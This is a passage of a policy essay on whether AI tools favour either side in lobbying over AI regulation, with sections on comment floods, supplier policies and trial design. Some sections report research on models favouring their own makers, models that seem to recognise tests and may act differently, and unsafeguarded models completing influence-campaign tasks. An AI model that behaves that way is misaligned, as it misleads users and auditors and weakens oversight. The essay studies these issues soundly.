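Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to know how common flooding is. Their dataset can include only surges that somebody noticed and blamed on AI. Only 25 cases have figures for submission volumes, and some of the surges they charted began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

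Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, mostly with small measures such as guidance on using AI. In a quarter of the cases they adopted AI tools, for instance to analyse the sentiment of public comments on English local plans. In 17% they added obstacles such as fees or blocks. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Japanese officials used internet addresses to block some submissions to an energy policy consultation, and officials in Japan and Germany dismissed consultation responses in batches.

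These measures seem to have worked, in that the services kept running. But when officials dismiss a batch, they also discard the sincere letters in it. Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to become the default because it is quick to introduce, while better systems take years. They warn that friction deters poorer and less digitally literate people most.

### From the letters experiment to the closed inbox

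In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell AI letters from human ones, and published the results in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023). Students wrote letters on six policy issues, and the researchers used those letters to prompt GPT-3, then a leading language model, to write hundreds more. They sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, randomly assigning AI-written and human-written letters, and counted the replies. The reply rates were statistically indistinguishable on three issues, and on the other three the rate for AI letters was about two percentage points lower on average.

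A reply is only a modest measure of influence, since an office can send a polite acknowledgement without anyone changing their mind. But the experiment used a model far weaker than today's and still showed that an office could spend staff time on constituents who had not written their own letters.

Some MPs' offices no longer treat every email alike, at least in Britain. Media Drum World, summarising reporting by The Guardian, quotes a Labour MP's caseworker who says half her office's emails now involve AI. Another MP's office has stopped replying to one-click email campaigns to concentrate on individual cases. Complaints to councils that used to run to about two pages are now often ten times as long, according to the head of an association of council lawyers, and some cite laws from other countries. The regulator of information requests still tells public bodies to treat an AI-drafted request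 as a request.

The advantage that Kreps and Kriner found may already be shrinking for mass campaigns. It probably remains for short, local letters about one person's problem, which AI can also write.

### Delay or a voice

If officials have to read and answer every comment they receive, a large volume takes more of their time, and the delay helps whoever prefers the existing law. The Los Angeles rules went back to a committee after the vote, and months later the district still had not announced a date for reconsidering them. If a regulator proposed the country's first detailed standard for AI audits, 50,000 differently worded objections could delay it by a year.

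Like the veto points in Congress, large numbers of public comments can hinder people who want to remove rules as well as those who want to add them. Agencies usually have to take comments on repeals, so Food & Water Watch could ask its supporters to oppose a rollback. A flood of letters would also slow California or New York if either tried to weaken its AI safety law through a public process.

The opposing argument is that AI helps people who never used to write. In Britain, Hannah and Paul George estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours on the planning process when they opposed the conversion of a building near their home into a mosque. They then built Objector, which scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection and writes the letter. A neighbour with a job and no lawyer can now do in minutes the kind of work developers hire consultants to do. Kreps and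 Kriner's letters would have been just as useful to someone who struggles with written English. The staff member whose office stopped answering click-to-email campaigns also accepts that AI can help people who find it hard to put their problems into words.

AI tools can give more citizens a voice and also delay decisions, because many of the new comments are objections. A service that makes it easy to oppose a housing project, for example, does both. On AI rules, the letters would reflect the public's lean towards regulation only if a representative sample of people wrote. Hardly anyone knows when a comment period on AI audits is open, and most people who find out will hear of it from a campaign with a mailing list. An AI assistant that alerted its users to relevant consultations would change that, and it would help unorganised people more than faster writing does.

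People who don't use AI could end up worst off. If the number of letters grows tenfold and officials give each one a tenth of its former weight, groups that multiplied their letters tenfold keep the same influence, while someone who still writes one careful letter by hand loses nine tenths of hers. Lobbyists who work through meetings lose none. If officials start to distrust letters in general, the side that depends on them most will lose the most influence, even if it never sent a false one.

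### Identity checks, length limits and summaries

California's Senate Bill 1159, which takes effect in January 2027, specifies that an AI system is not a "person" with a right to request records or speak at public meetings. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). People may still use AI for their own letters at an ordinary human volume. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the Los Angeles emails, the ban would not have applied to them, even if many were forged.

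A second California law covers forgery more directly. According to the Assembly Elections Committee's (2026) summary, it forbids organisations that employ lobbyists from faking public support or using a person's name without permission. But the summary refers to messages to state officials, so the law may not cover messages to regional boards like the two air districts.

Checking who sent a letter would do more than either law to stop impersonation. Both air districts have considered replacing email with an online form, which could send each writer a link to confirm the message. The form would have to send the link immediately. When the Los Angeles district wrote to people afterwards, 167 of 172 did not reply, so discarding every unconfirmed letter would have thrown out nearly all of them, genuine or not.

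A prompt check on commenters would help groups with real supporters, on either side, and hurt those that rely on borrowed names. It would also deter some honest people. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed the California bill, pointed out that people may comment at local public meetings under an alias, and that officials could not accurately tell humans from machines without invading someone's privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare an inconvenient person to be an AI. In the dispute over AI rules, the person with the most to lose might be an engineer who wants to warn a regulator about her employer. She would need a way to prove that she is a real person without revealing her identity to the agency.

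Ombudsmen in Britain are introducing length limits. A two-page limit would stop 200-page complaints but do nothing about 20,000 short emails. It would suit ordinary writers, who rarely need more than two pages, but could keep academics and companies from reporting their measurements in full. It would also favor trade associations, which can use a meeting to explain what they left out, over small nonprofits without that access. An agency could avoid these problems by capping the letter and letting people attach data.

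Fees also favor groups with more money. At $5 a letter, a well-funded campaign could pay the $100,000 for 20,000 letters from its supporters, but the fee might deter a pensioner with one complaint.

AI summaries could do the most to make sending large numbers of letters useless, for example when an aide asks a model for each side's best arguments. A list of distinct arguments helps whichever side has more arguments and fewer people to make them. But if officials ask what share of letters is in favour, volume matters again, and the summary makes a majority that someone paid for look like real public opinion. A summary can also omit a fact that only one commenter knew, so someone would still have to read a sample of the originals to check what the model left out.

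An agency can measure public opinion without relying on the comments it receives. Sanchez calls the ballot "probably the most verified form of public comment we have", since each voter counts once and nobody can produce 20,000 voters overnight, but a yes-or-no vote is a poor way to settle the details of a rule. A survey of randomly chosen residents would cost far less than a referendum and could ask about those details. On the broad question of whether to regulate AI, a survey would probably favour the side that wants stricter rules. Agencies could then go back to using comments as evidence about which regulation would work.

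## How the companies that supply the models could tilt the contest

If a campaign uses a model to write 20,000 letters and an aide uses the same model to summarise them, both rely on the company that built it. A few companies supply most of the models that both sides use, and some people expect those companies to gain the most when everyone has equal tools. If the two sides' efforts cancel out, small differences in the arguments the models produce, the requests they refuse or the points they leave out could decide the outcome.

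After reporting its experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that if only one side can get the best AI, that side gains. If both can, the companies that build the models gain, because they decide which positions their models "will, and will not, argue for". Equal access, the main reason to expect AI's effects to cancel out, does not prevent this. The companies also largely control how accurate the persuasion is. Some models in the experiments made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, but listeners could hardly tell the difference. Campaigns struggle to find people who want to talk to their chatbots, whereas hundreds of millions of people already talk to the companies' general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics.

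The philosopher McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, worries about AI's effect on the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss public questions. Newspapers, universities and think tanks now supply most of these arguments, and they do so slowly because somebody has to think of each one and get it published. The marketplace works well if it offers a fair sample of the good arguments on every side. AI could fill it with new arguments in minutes, and only a few companies can afford to build a leading model, so those companies could determine how well each side is represented. McKenna thinks this would be a problem even if the companies meant well, since they could be wrong about which arguments are good.

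McKenna based the case on quantity and control, and did not expect AI to argue much better than people. The later finding that AI beats champion debaters strengthens the case. But the company that builds a model doesn't choose what most users ask for. The same model will write a lobbyist a memo against audits and her opponent a memo in favour. The company has the most influence when it refuses a request or when users let the model choose what to say.

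### How models treat their own makers

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models are lenient toward the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly through an automated search of the New York Times and of popular links on the technology forum Hacker News. Then they asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories, using 25 different prompts. Some prompts asked for a summary or for missing context, while others asked whether to boycott the company or quit a job there. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for tone, substance and completeness, with high scores for answers that favored the company. Finke and Casper did not tell these judges which model had written an answer.

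They then compared how each company's models treated its own bad news and other companies' bad news, adjusting for how bad each story was and how lenient each model was in general. They put the difference on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a company's models defended it completely in every answer and condemned every rival. The last column converts the scores into points on the judges' five-point scale.

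| Maker | Extra kindness to its own maker (−1 to 1) | In points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 |

The results for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are far too large to be chance, and the other three are indistinguishable from zero. A careful reader might notice a gap of 0.59 points, but detecting one of 0.14 took thousands of answers. Anthropic's models may sometimes have been kinder to Anthropic by doubting the story they were given. A keyword search found signs that they suspected a story was made up in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. Claude also sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made it and that its view deserved some scepticism, which no other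 model did.

Finke and Casper do not know what caused the partiality. A company may have trained its models to protect it, either deliberately or by accident, for example by training them on its employees' writing. The partiality may also have arisen on its own. At all four companies the newest model was the least partial, which may be progress or may mean that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

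Only two of the 25 prompts were about regulation. One asked whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more. Given an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, a DeepSeek model answered no, adding that "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." Finke and Casper picked that answer as an unusually favourable one. The experiment gives almost no evidence of how the models would discuss a bill like the RAISE Act.

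Models biased toward their makers would not all favor the same side on an AI bill. Anthropic funds campaigns for stricter rules, so a model biased toward Anthropic might favor them. But much of the public case for regulating AI companies comes from news of their failures, and someone told by a chatbot that an incident was minor has less reason to want a law about it. If every supplier's models played down their maker's failures, the side that wants lighter rules would probably gain a little, whatever the suppliers wanted.

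### The slant in policy advice

Models may also lean towards regulation in general. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado asked 24 models for policy suggestions for the European Union on 20 topics and had GPT-4o-mini classify the 14,400 suggestions. More than 80% leaned left. The result for Britain was similar, and some of those suggestions called for more government regulation. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2025) tested models on American politics in four ways, including whether their wording was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. The models that the public uses mostly leaned left on all four measures.

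Ordinary readers see the slant too. In an experiment that Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning.

The size of the slant is much less certain than its direction. Rozado ranked one Google model as the least slanted of 20 and two others as the most slanted, while the people in Harrison's account found Google's models the least slanted of eight companies'. A reader of Rozado's European analysis suggested that the slant may be unintended, because people on the left write far more texts that tell governments what to do. A model asked for policy recommendations would then draw on white papers, academic articles and opinion columns whose writers mostly want the government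 to act. If so, the slant comes partly from the question, and it would appear when an aide asks a model what the government should do about AI.

These tests used models that are now well out of date. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven later chatbots, and most of those that answered still leaned left. The researchers acknowledged that quizzes oversimplify people's views. Grok, for example, had moved right on one quiz but scored as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

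Grok is also the clearest case of an owner deliberately changing a model's default answers. In July 2025 its answer to a user was that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day a new version's answer was low birth rates. A supplier could presumably change its chatbot's usual answer about an AI bill just as quickly in the week before a vote. Governments can also pressure suppliers. Brookings describes an executive order that limits federal purchases to models with "ideological neutrality" and counts concepts such as "systemic racism" as bias.

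A model's lean towards regulation would help the side that wants stricter rules only when users ask open questions. An aide who asks such a model what Congress should do about AI would probably get more suggestions for adding duties than for removing them, but a lobbyist who asks for arguments against the RAISE Act will get them. A left-leaning model would not necessarily favour strict AI rules, since most Republican voters also think the government does too little to regulate AI. Nobody seems to have measured how often the main chatbots recommend stricter or lighter AI rules when asked an open question.

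### What neutral answers favour

Companies could try to remove the slant by making their models neutral. In the experiment that Harrison describes, people found models' answers less biased, better and more trustworthy when the models were told to take a neutral stance. But Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, recognised that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo, which is itself a kind of slant.

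Suppose a senator's aide asks a chatbot whether Congress should require audits of AI models, and it gives her four good reasons for and four against. If she was undecided, she will probably advise waiting. Waiting leaves current law in place, as the veto points in Congress tend to do. That helps the side that wants lighter rules when Congress is considering new federal duties, and the side that wants stricter rules when it is considering pre-empting state laws.

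A neutral answer also needs a middle position, and two answers that give each side the same number of words can place it differently. Mandatory audits look moderate if the strictest option mentioned is a pause on developing more powerful models, but if audits are the strictest option, merely publishing a safety framework looks moderate.

Giving each side equal space may not be fair, either. Far more Americans want more regulation of AI than want less, and an evenly divided answer makes the two groups look the same size. In McKenna's ideal market, the mix of arguments on offer would reflect how good each side's arguments are, regardless of public opinion. But people who disagree about AI rules mostly also disagree about which side has the better arguments.

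### Rules on political work

Suppliers also decide whether people may use their models for politics. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban use for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" (discouraging people from voting). OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use the models for internal memos, research summaries, and speeches or talking points that a person will deliver, but not to write campaign emails, decide which voter gets which message or run a public chatbot. OpenAI forbids personalised messages even if a person checks each one before it goes out.

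A bill is not a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, so this definition doesn't cover most work on AI rules. The ban on lobbying might, but the page doesn't define lobbying. Read literally, the ban would stop both a nonprofit and a trade association from using ChatGPT to write to a senator about the FRONTIER Act. In June, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) pointed out similarly loose wording in OpenAI's election rules. The company's election statement prohibited only scaled campaign messaging, while its formal policy banned any use for political campaigning. A vague rule lets a company choose whom to stop, though no public evidence suggests OpenAI has enforced its rules more strictly against either side of the AI dispute.

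Anthropic has loosened its rules, which used to forbid customers to advocate for "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" or to lobby officials about legislation. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* replaced this with narrower bans on targeting voters and on uses that deceive people or disrupt democratic processes, because users had complained that the old rule got in the way of policy research and political writing. Both sides can now use Claude to write to a senator about the RAISE Act, which the old rule prohibited. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes testing its models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections, and counts writing campaign content as legitimate.

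Other suppliers have different policies. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok, begins with the aim to "maximize your control" over how you use the service. Perplexity, which helps to fund Leading the Future, bans the use of its product for political campaigns, according to Bernard.

A rule that applies to everyone can still favour one side. OpenAI allows talking points for a meeting but not mass emails to voters, and a similar rule for lobbying would favour organisations that can get meetings. In the earlier example, where text was 80% of the stricter-rules side's work and 40% of the other side's, AI raised the stricter-rules side's chance of winning from 20% to 36%. Suppose the supplier bans mass letters, which make up half of the stricter-rules side's text work, but allows the memos and briefings that make up all of the other side's. Work that took the stricter-rules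 side 100 hours without AI now takes 64 rather than 28. The other side also needs 64, so the stricter-rules side's chance falls back to 20%. I chose these figures so that the gain would cancel exactly, but any ban does more harm to the side that depends more on the banned work.

### Access, price and custom models

A supplier could also refuse to serve one side, which would leave that side as badly placed as a late adopter until it found another supplier. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, though users can appeal. It may also exempt chosen partners from some of its bans, case by case. It gives national security work as an example, but in principle the same power could let one campaign do what the supplier forbids the other to do.

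Suppliers already restrict access to their strongest models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, for security reasons. Bernard reports that OpenAI has offered makers of voting systems advanced access to its models for cyber defence. These restrictions leave suppliers with capabilities that neither side can buy. Before releasing its latest models, Anthropic tested whether they could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With their safeguards and training in place, the models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half. Anthropic published this as a warning and judged that the models would still need substantial human direction. But a company that can switch off a model's safeguards for a test can also use the model that way for other purposes, which its customers cannot do.

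Pricing would probably tilt the contest less. Any supplier that overcharged one side would lose that side's business to a competitor. Discounts for big customers would favour big organisations, but for most campaigns the cost of a model is small compared with salaries and airtime.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen material, could matter more. Rozado fine-tuned one experimental model to be reliably left-wing and another to be reliably right-wing, and noted that this costs relatively little. The conservative social network Gab tuned its Arya model to give conservative answers, and Brookings found that it did so on almost every question. But Arya also contradicted itself on 42.5% of the questions when asked again, and it jumbled the letters of its replies. Suppliers decide which customers may tune their best models. OpenAI also forbids people to use its models'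 output to train substitutes for them, so a group that had ChatGPT write thousands of practice letters for its own lobbying model might break OpenAI's rules.

### Rival makers, open models and audits

The suppliers disagree about AI rules. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has funded Leading the Future, while Anthropic supports the other side and its employees can now give to candidates through a committee the company set up in April, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports. If each company tilted its models towards its own view, the tilts would partly cancel, by an amount that depended on how many people used each model. For example, if a supplier used by 60% of the public moved its users half a point towards lighter rules, and another used by 20% moved its users half a point towards stricter ones, the public as a whole would move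 0.2 points towards lighter rules.

Competition between the companies doesn't help where their interests agree. They disagree about pre-emption, but most of them would probably prefer not to share windfall profits with the public. That proposal is one of the ideas that, according to the Center for AI Policy essays, nobody had written up. If every company's chatbot made it sound naive, no competitor would have a reason to correct that impression.

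Open-weight models are a better check on refusals, because anyone can download and run them and no company can take back the copies. In January 2024 OpenAI cut off Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC that supported him. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. In the earlier persuasion experiments, selecting the most persuasive replies also made a small free model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. This weakens McKenna's point about the cost of building a model, because a campaign can run an existing one instead.

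Open models do much less to counter slant in default answers. Most people will ask whichever chatbot is already on their phone, and downloading a model does not remove its slant. Finke and Casper found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, favoured OpenAI about as much as the company's closed models did. Somebody could train the slant out, but they would have to notice it first.

Outsiders can check models for this kind of tilt without a company's help, as Finke and Casper did. Their audit was unusually easy because they compared how the same models treated different companies, so they did not have to decide the right answer to any question. An auditor could run a similar test on AI rules by asking a model for one letter supporting the RAISE Act and one opposing it, then checking whether it refused one or wrote it worse. Anthropic runs a test of this kind before each release,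 in which a model scores badly if it defends one view at length and gives the opposing view a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Brookings criticised the companies' own bias tests as too opaque for outsiders to tell whether anyone could game them, but Anthropic has published the method and data for this one so that others can repeat it. Rozado wants independent organisations to monitor all the suppliers.

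An audit can go out of date overnight if a supplier changes its model as quickly as Musk changed Grok. Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and in at least 23 of Finke and Casper's transcripts, the output from Claude models mentioned that someone might be testing them. Agreeing on what counts as fair is harder. McKenna expects any conditions for acceptable AI persuasion to become a new political dispute, because people disagree about whether a given use meets them. An auditor who marked a model down for mentioning the risk of human extinction, or for leaving it out, would be taking a side in the argument over AI rules. Comparing paired letters avoids that problem, but it would not detect the harm from a ban on mass letters, because the model would refuse both sides equally.

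## How to measure which side gains when both use AI

An audit can show that a model writes equally good letters for and against the RAISE Act, but not which side wins after both send them. Most experiments on AI persuasion and drafting can't show this either, because they compared a person using AI with someone working without it. That measures how much AI helps its user and leaves out the opponent.

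The quantity to measure is the outcome when both sides have AI minus the outcome when neither has it. For the stricter-rules side's chance of winning, that is:

net effect of AI = chance when both have AI − chance when neither has it

A positive result means that AI helps the side that wants stricter rules, and a negative result means that it helps the other side. A result near zero means that the effects cancel out. The same subtraction works for any outcome that people can score, such as the length of a reporting deadline or the safety of the final text.

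### Why one-sided studies don't add up

An experiment needs four conditions to show how the two sides' uses of AI combine. The table uses the earlier example from the contest model, in which AI made the stricter-rules side 3.57 times as effective and the lighter-rules side 1.56 times as effective.

| Who has AI | Effective effort, stricter side against lighter side | Chance for the stricter-rules side |
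|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 against 4 | 20% |
| Stricter-rules side only | 3.57 against 4 | 47% |
| Lighter-rules side only | 1 against 6.25 | 14% |
| Both | 3.57 against 6.25 | 36% |

Giving AI only to the stricter-rules side raises that side's chance by 27 points, and giving it only to the lighter-rules side lowers the same chance by 6. When both sides use AI, the true net gain is 16 points, so adding the results of those two studies would overestimate it at 21.

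The sum is too high because a gain in effort matters more in a close contest. The lighter-rules side's AI lowers its opponent's chance by only 6 points when that chance is 20%, but by 11 points when the opponent's own AI has already raised it to 47%.

If Tullock's formula were exactly right, a researcher could avoid the mistake by working with odds. The stricter-rules side starts with odds of 1 to 4. Its own AI multiplies those odds by 3.57 and its opponent's AI divides them by 1.56, which gives the correct 36% chance of winning without data from any contest in which both sides have AI. But nobody knows whether that formula fits lobbying. Under the rival formula, which depends on the difference between the two efforts, the same multipliers would give the stricter-rules side a 45% chance when only it has AI, 8% when only its opponent does, and 22% when both do, instead of 47%, 14% and 36%.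 Adding the two one-sided effects would then give a gain of 13 points, while the true net gain would be about 2. The two formulas nearly agree when only the stricter-rules side has AI and disagree most when both sides have it, so contests in which both sides have AI would best test which formula is closer to the truth.

*When AI Joins the Table* reports an experiment that used all four conditions on a business deal. The 120 participants, senior executives on negotiation courses, played two law firms bargaining over a set of law books. The experiment ran each condition 15 times. People with AI used it during an hour of preparation and could consult it again only in a three-minute break during the 35-minute negotiation. When only the buyers had AI, they got deals 48.2% better than their counterparts did, and when only the sellers had it, their outcomes were 40.6% better. When both sides had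 AI, the gap between them was only 2.2%, and their combined gains were 84.4% higher than in negotiations without AI.

Fifteen negotiations per condition are too few to measure so small a gap precisely. The rise in combined gains is more interesting, because an experiment that recorded only who won would have missed it. A study of AI rules should therefore score the quality of the final text as well as which side it favours.

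### A trial with opposite briefs

Suppose a fictional state is considering a short AI bill much like the RAISE Act. Five clauses are still open: which developers the law covers, how soon they must report an incident, what they must publish, who audits them and how large the fines are. Researchers recruit lobbyists, advocates and legislative drafters, put them in teams of three, and toss a coin to decide which of two teams argues for the stricter version of each clause. A second random draw decides whether both teams, one of them or neither may use AI.

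Each team has one working day. In the morning, it writes its preferred wording and a memo defending it. In the afternoon, it reads the other team's submission and replies. The trial includes replies because AI may make it easier to raise objections than to answer them, and the morning's work alone would not show this.

Three former committee staff then judge each contest without knowing who had AI. They get 45 minutes, about as much attention as a busy office might give a bill, and vote on each clause for the stricter wording, the lighter wording or no provision at all. The judges can choose no provision because real legislators often do nothing. The main outcomes are the text the judges adopt and their votes. The researchers can also count factual errors, and later ask other people to score how safe each final bill would be.

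Because a coin flip assigns the sides, the two teams should be equally skilled on average. A net effect would mean that AI argues one case better than the other, perhaps because one case suits written argument or because the model has a slant. To study what happens when a trade association with ninety lobbyists faces a five-person nonprofit, researchers would have to make the teams unequal, for example by giving one side more staff or letting it meet the judges in person.

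Law schools have already developed much of the scoring method. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) describes a trial in which 127 law students did six assignments without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with a legal research tool called Vincent AI. Both tools improved quality on four of the six. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, specifies that law professors grade each piece from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that a newer trial by some of the same researchers, with about 100 students, found that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. But none of these students had an opponent whose work also improved, so the trials don't measure which side gains when both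 use AI.

Keeping the judges blind is hard because people who read a lot of AI text often recognise it. Researchers could leave the memos unedited, ask the judges afterwards to guess which teams had AI, and report whether they guessed better than chance. This is better than rewriting every memo in one house style and capping its length. Length and speed accounted for much of AI's lead over human persuaders, so a cap would remove part of the effect being measured.

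### How many contests it would take

If AI raised the stricter-rules side's chance of winning from 20% to 36%, researchers would need about 120 contests with AI on both sides and 120 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. With two teams of three in each contest, that is 1,440 people for a day. At $100 an hour, wages would total about $1.2 million. Detecting a smaller shift, from 20% to 25%, would take about 1,100 contests in each condition.

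Testing whether the one-sided effects add up takes far more data. The test looks for an interaction, meaning that the effect of one side's AI depends on whether the other side has it too. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is twice as large for an interaction as for a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, a study needs four times the precision, which takes 16 times as many people. In the worked example, the interaction is less than 5 points, the gap between the expected 21 and the true 16. Detecting it would take about 2,800 contests in each of the four conditions.

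A researcher with a limited budget should therefore run most of the contests with AI on both sides or on neither, because comparing those two conditions shows which side gains when both use AI. The one-sided conditions help explain the result and can have fewer contests.

Scoring each clause separately, instead of recording one winner per bill, would also get more information from every contest. Each judge can also make many comparisons. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* reports that 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons between answers. AI answers won 75% of them. But those comparisons still reflect the tastes of only 16 people, and if a committee's members happened to dislike audits, that bias would affect every contest.

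AI graders would be cheaper than human ones. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), researchers graded each answer ten times with AI and averaged the scores. They compared the results with scores from other AI models and from people who graded a random tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI. A policy trial would need a stricter check, because a grader biased towards regulation would favour the same team in every contest. The grader could also favour text written by its own model.

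### Keeping the comparison honest

The condition without AI may be the hardest to run. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, had this problem when it repeated an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure the working time of developers who ran several AI agents at once.

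Lobbyists who use AI for most of their work would probably refuse as well. If researchers recruited real groups from both sides and one side refused more often, the trial would compare that side's least enthusiastic users with everyone on the other side. Tossing the coin only after people have agreed to every condition avoids this, because nobody knows when they sign up which case they will argue.

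*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar rule at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference. The organisers randomised only reviewers who had said they would work under either a strict or a permissive AI policy, and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. That left 1,008 reviewers under the strict policy and 912 under the permissive one. The organisers ran some of the reviews through an AI-text detector, and compared reviews of the same 940 papers under both policies so that differences between papers could not distort the result. A lobbying trial could give the same bill to teams in all four conditions for the same reason. Its results, like those of the conference, would apply only to people willing to work without AI.

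In a few years there may be too few such people for a useful trial. Researchers could then let the control group use last year's model instead of working without AI, and measure how better AI changes the balance between the two sides. This comparison is arguably more useful for 2027, since neither side is going to stop using AI.

A one-day experiment in a fictional state leaves out much of what decides real bills. The judges don't answer to voters, and no lobbyist has been meeting them for years. But running the experiment in a real legislature raises ethical problems. Kreps and Kriner's letters took up the time of legislators' staff. Sending letters for and against a live AI bill could also change the law. Denying AI to a real advocacy group for an experiment could make it lose a vote it cares about.

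A simulation with paid volunteers avoids most of these problems, although some participants would have to argue against their own beliefs and should be free to decline. The trial would also produce hundreds of tested arguments about AI rules that campaigners would want. Researchers should publish them all at once so that neither side gets them first.

### Tracing campaign wording into law

Outside the laboratory, the most developed method is to search enacted laws for a campaign's wording. Center for Public Integrity's *About this report* explains how reporters at USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the center did this for American state bills. They collected nearly a million bills, almost all from 2010 to October 2018, and more than 2,100 model bills written by interest groups. Software reduced each word to its root and searched for strings of six or more words that appeared in both a model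 and a bill. It then scored each pair out of 100, using the longest shared string and the number of shared strings. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more. The Daily Beast's *At Least 10000 Bills Copy Language Pushed by Corporations* reports that they found more than 10,000 copied bills, over 2,100 of which became law.

AI undermines this method. The software missed bills that copied an idea in different words, and a lobbyist can now ask a model to reword a bill for each of the fifty states so that no six consecutive words match the original. The count of copied bills would then fall even if lobbyists were placing more of them.

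The method also depends on having both sides' drafts, and many groups keep their model bills private. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. A study that had one side's leaked drafts and only the other side's public ones would find more influence for the side whose drafts leaked.

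Software that compares meaning should cope better with rewording. *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2024) compares position papers from 2,558 lobby groups with speeches and amendments by members of the European Parliament from 2014 to 2019. For each amendment, a language model read the old and new wording and wrote a sentence that a lobby wanting the change might put in a position paper. The model's output reflected that changing "shall" to "should" turned a duty into a recommendation. For AI bills, a method like this might detect when "learning of it" becomes "confirming it" in an incident-reporting clause.

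Matching by meaning can also mislead, because people can agree without influencing each other. Suresh and colleagues had no verified list of which lobbies and politicians were aligned, so they checked their matches against retweets and published meetings. But a retweet may show only that the politician already agreed with the lobby.

Even an exact match doesn't show who influenced whom. Allies exchange talking points and drafts, which is why Pagliari and Young, in *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest Groups*, looked for shared passages in groups' letters about the same proposal. A clause that matches a small nonprofit's letter may have come from a larger ally. A side can also adopt its opponents' ideas. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislation*, point out that the requirement to buy health insurance in President Obama's health reform first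 appeared in Congress in Republican bills in 1993. A program that credits the earliest author would record the reform as a Republican success.

When a company and a nonprofit it funds make similar comments on a rule, an official who doesn't know about the money would count two independent opinions instead of one. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by companies' charitable foundations. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company in the year after receiving its money, and its comments were closer in content to the company's. When such a nonprofit had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment. The donations may have bought the nonprofits' views, or companies may have funded groups that already agreed with them,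 but the official would miscount in both cases.

Two groups that have never met may send similar comments if both ask the same AI model to write them. Researchers could estimate how much similarity to expect by asking the main models for comments on the rule without any group's input. Only similarity beyond that level would suggest coordination or influence.

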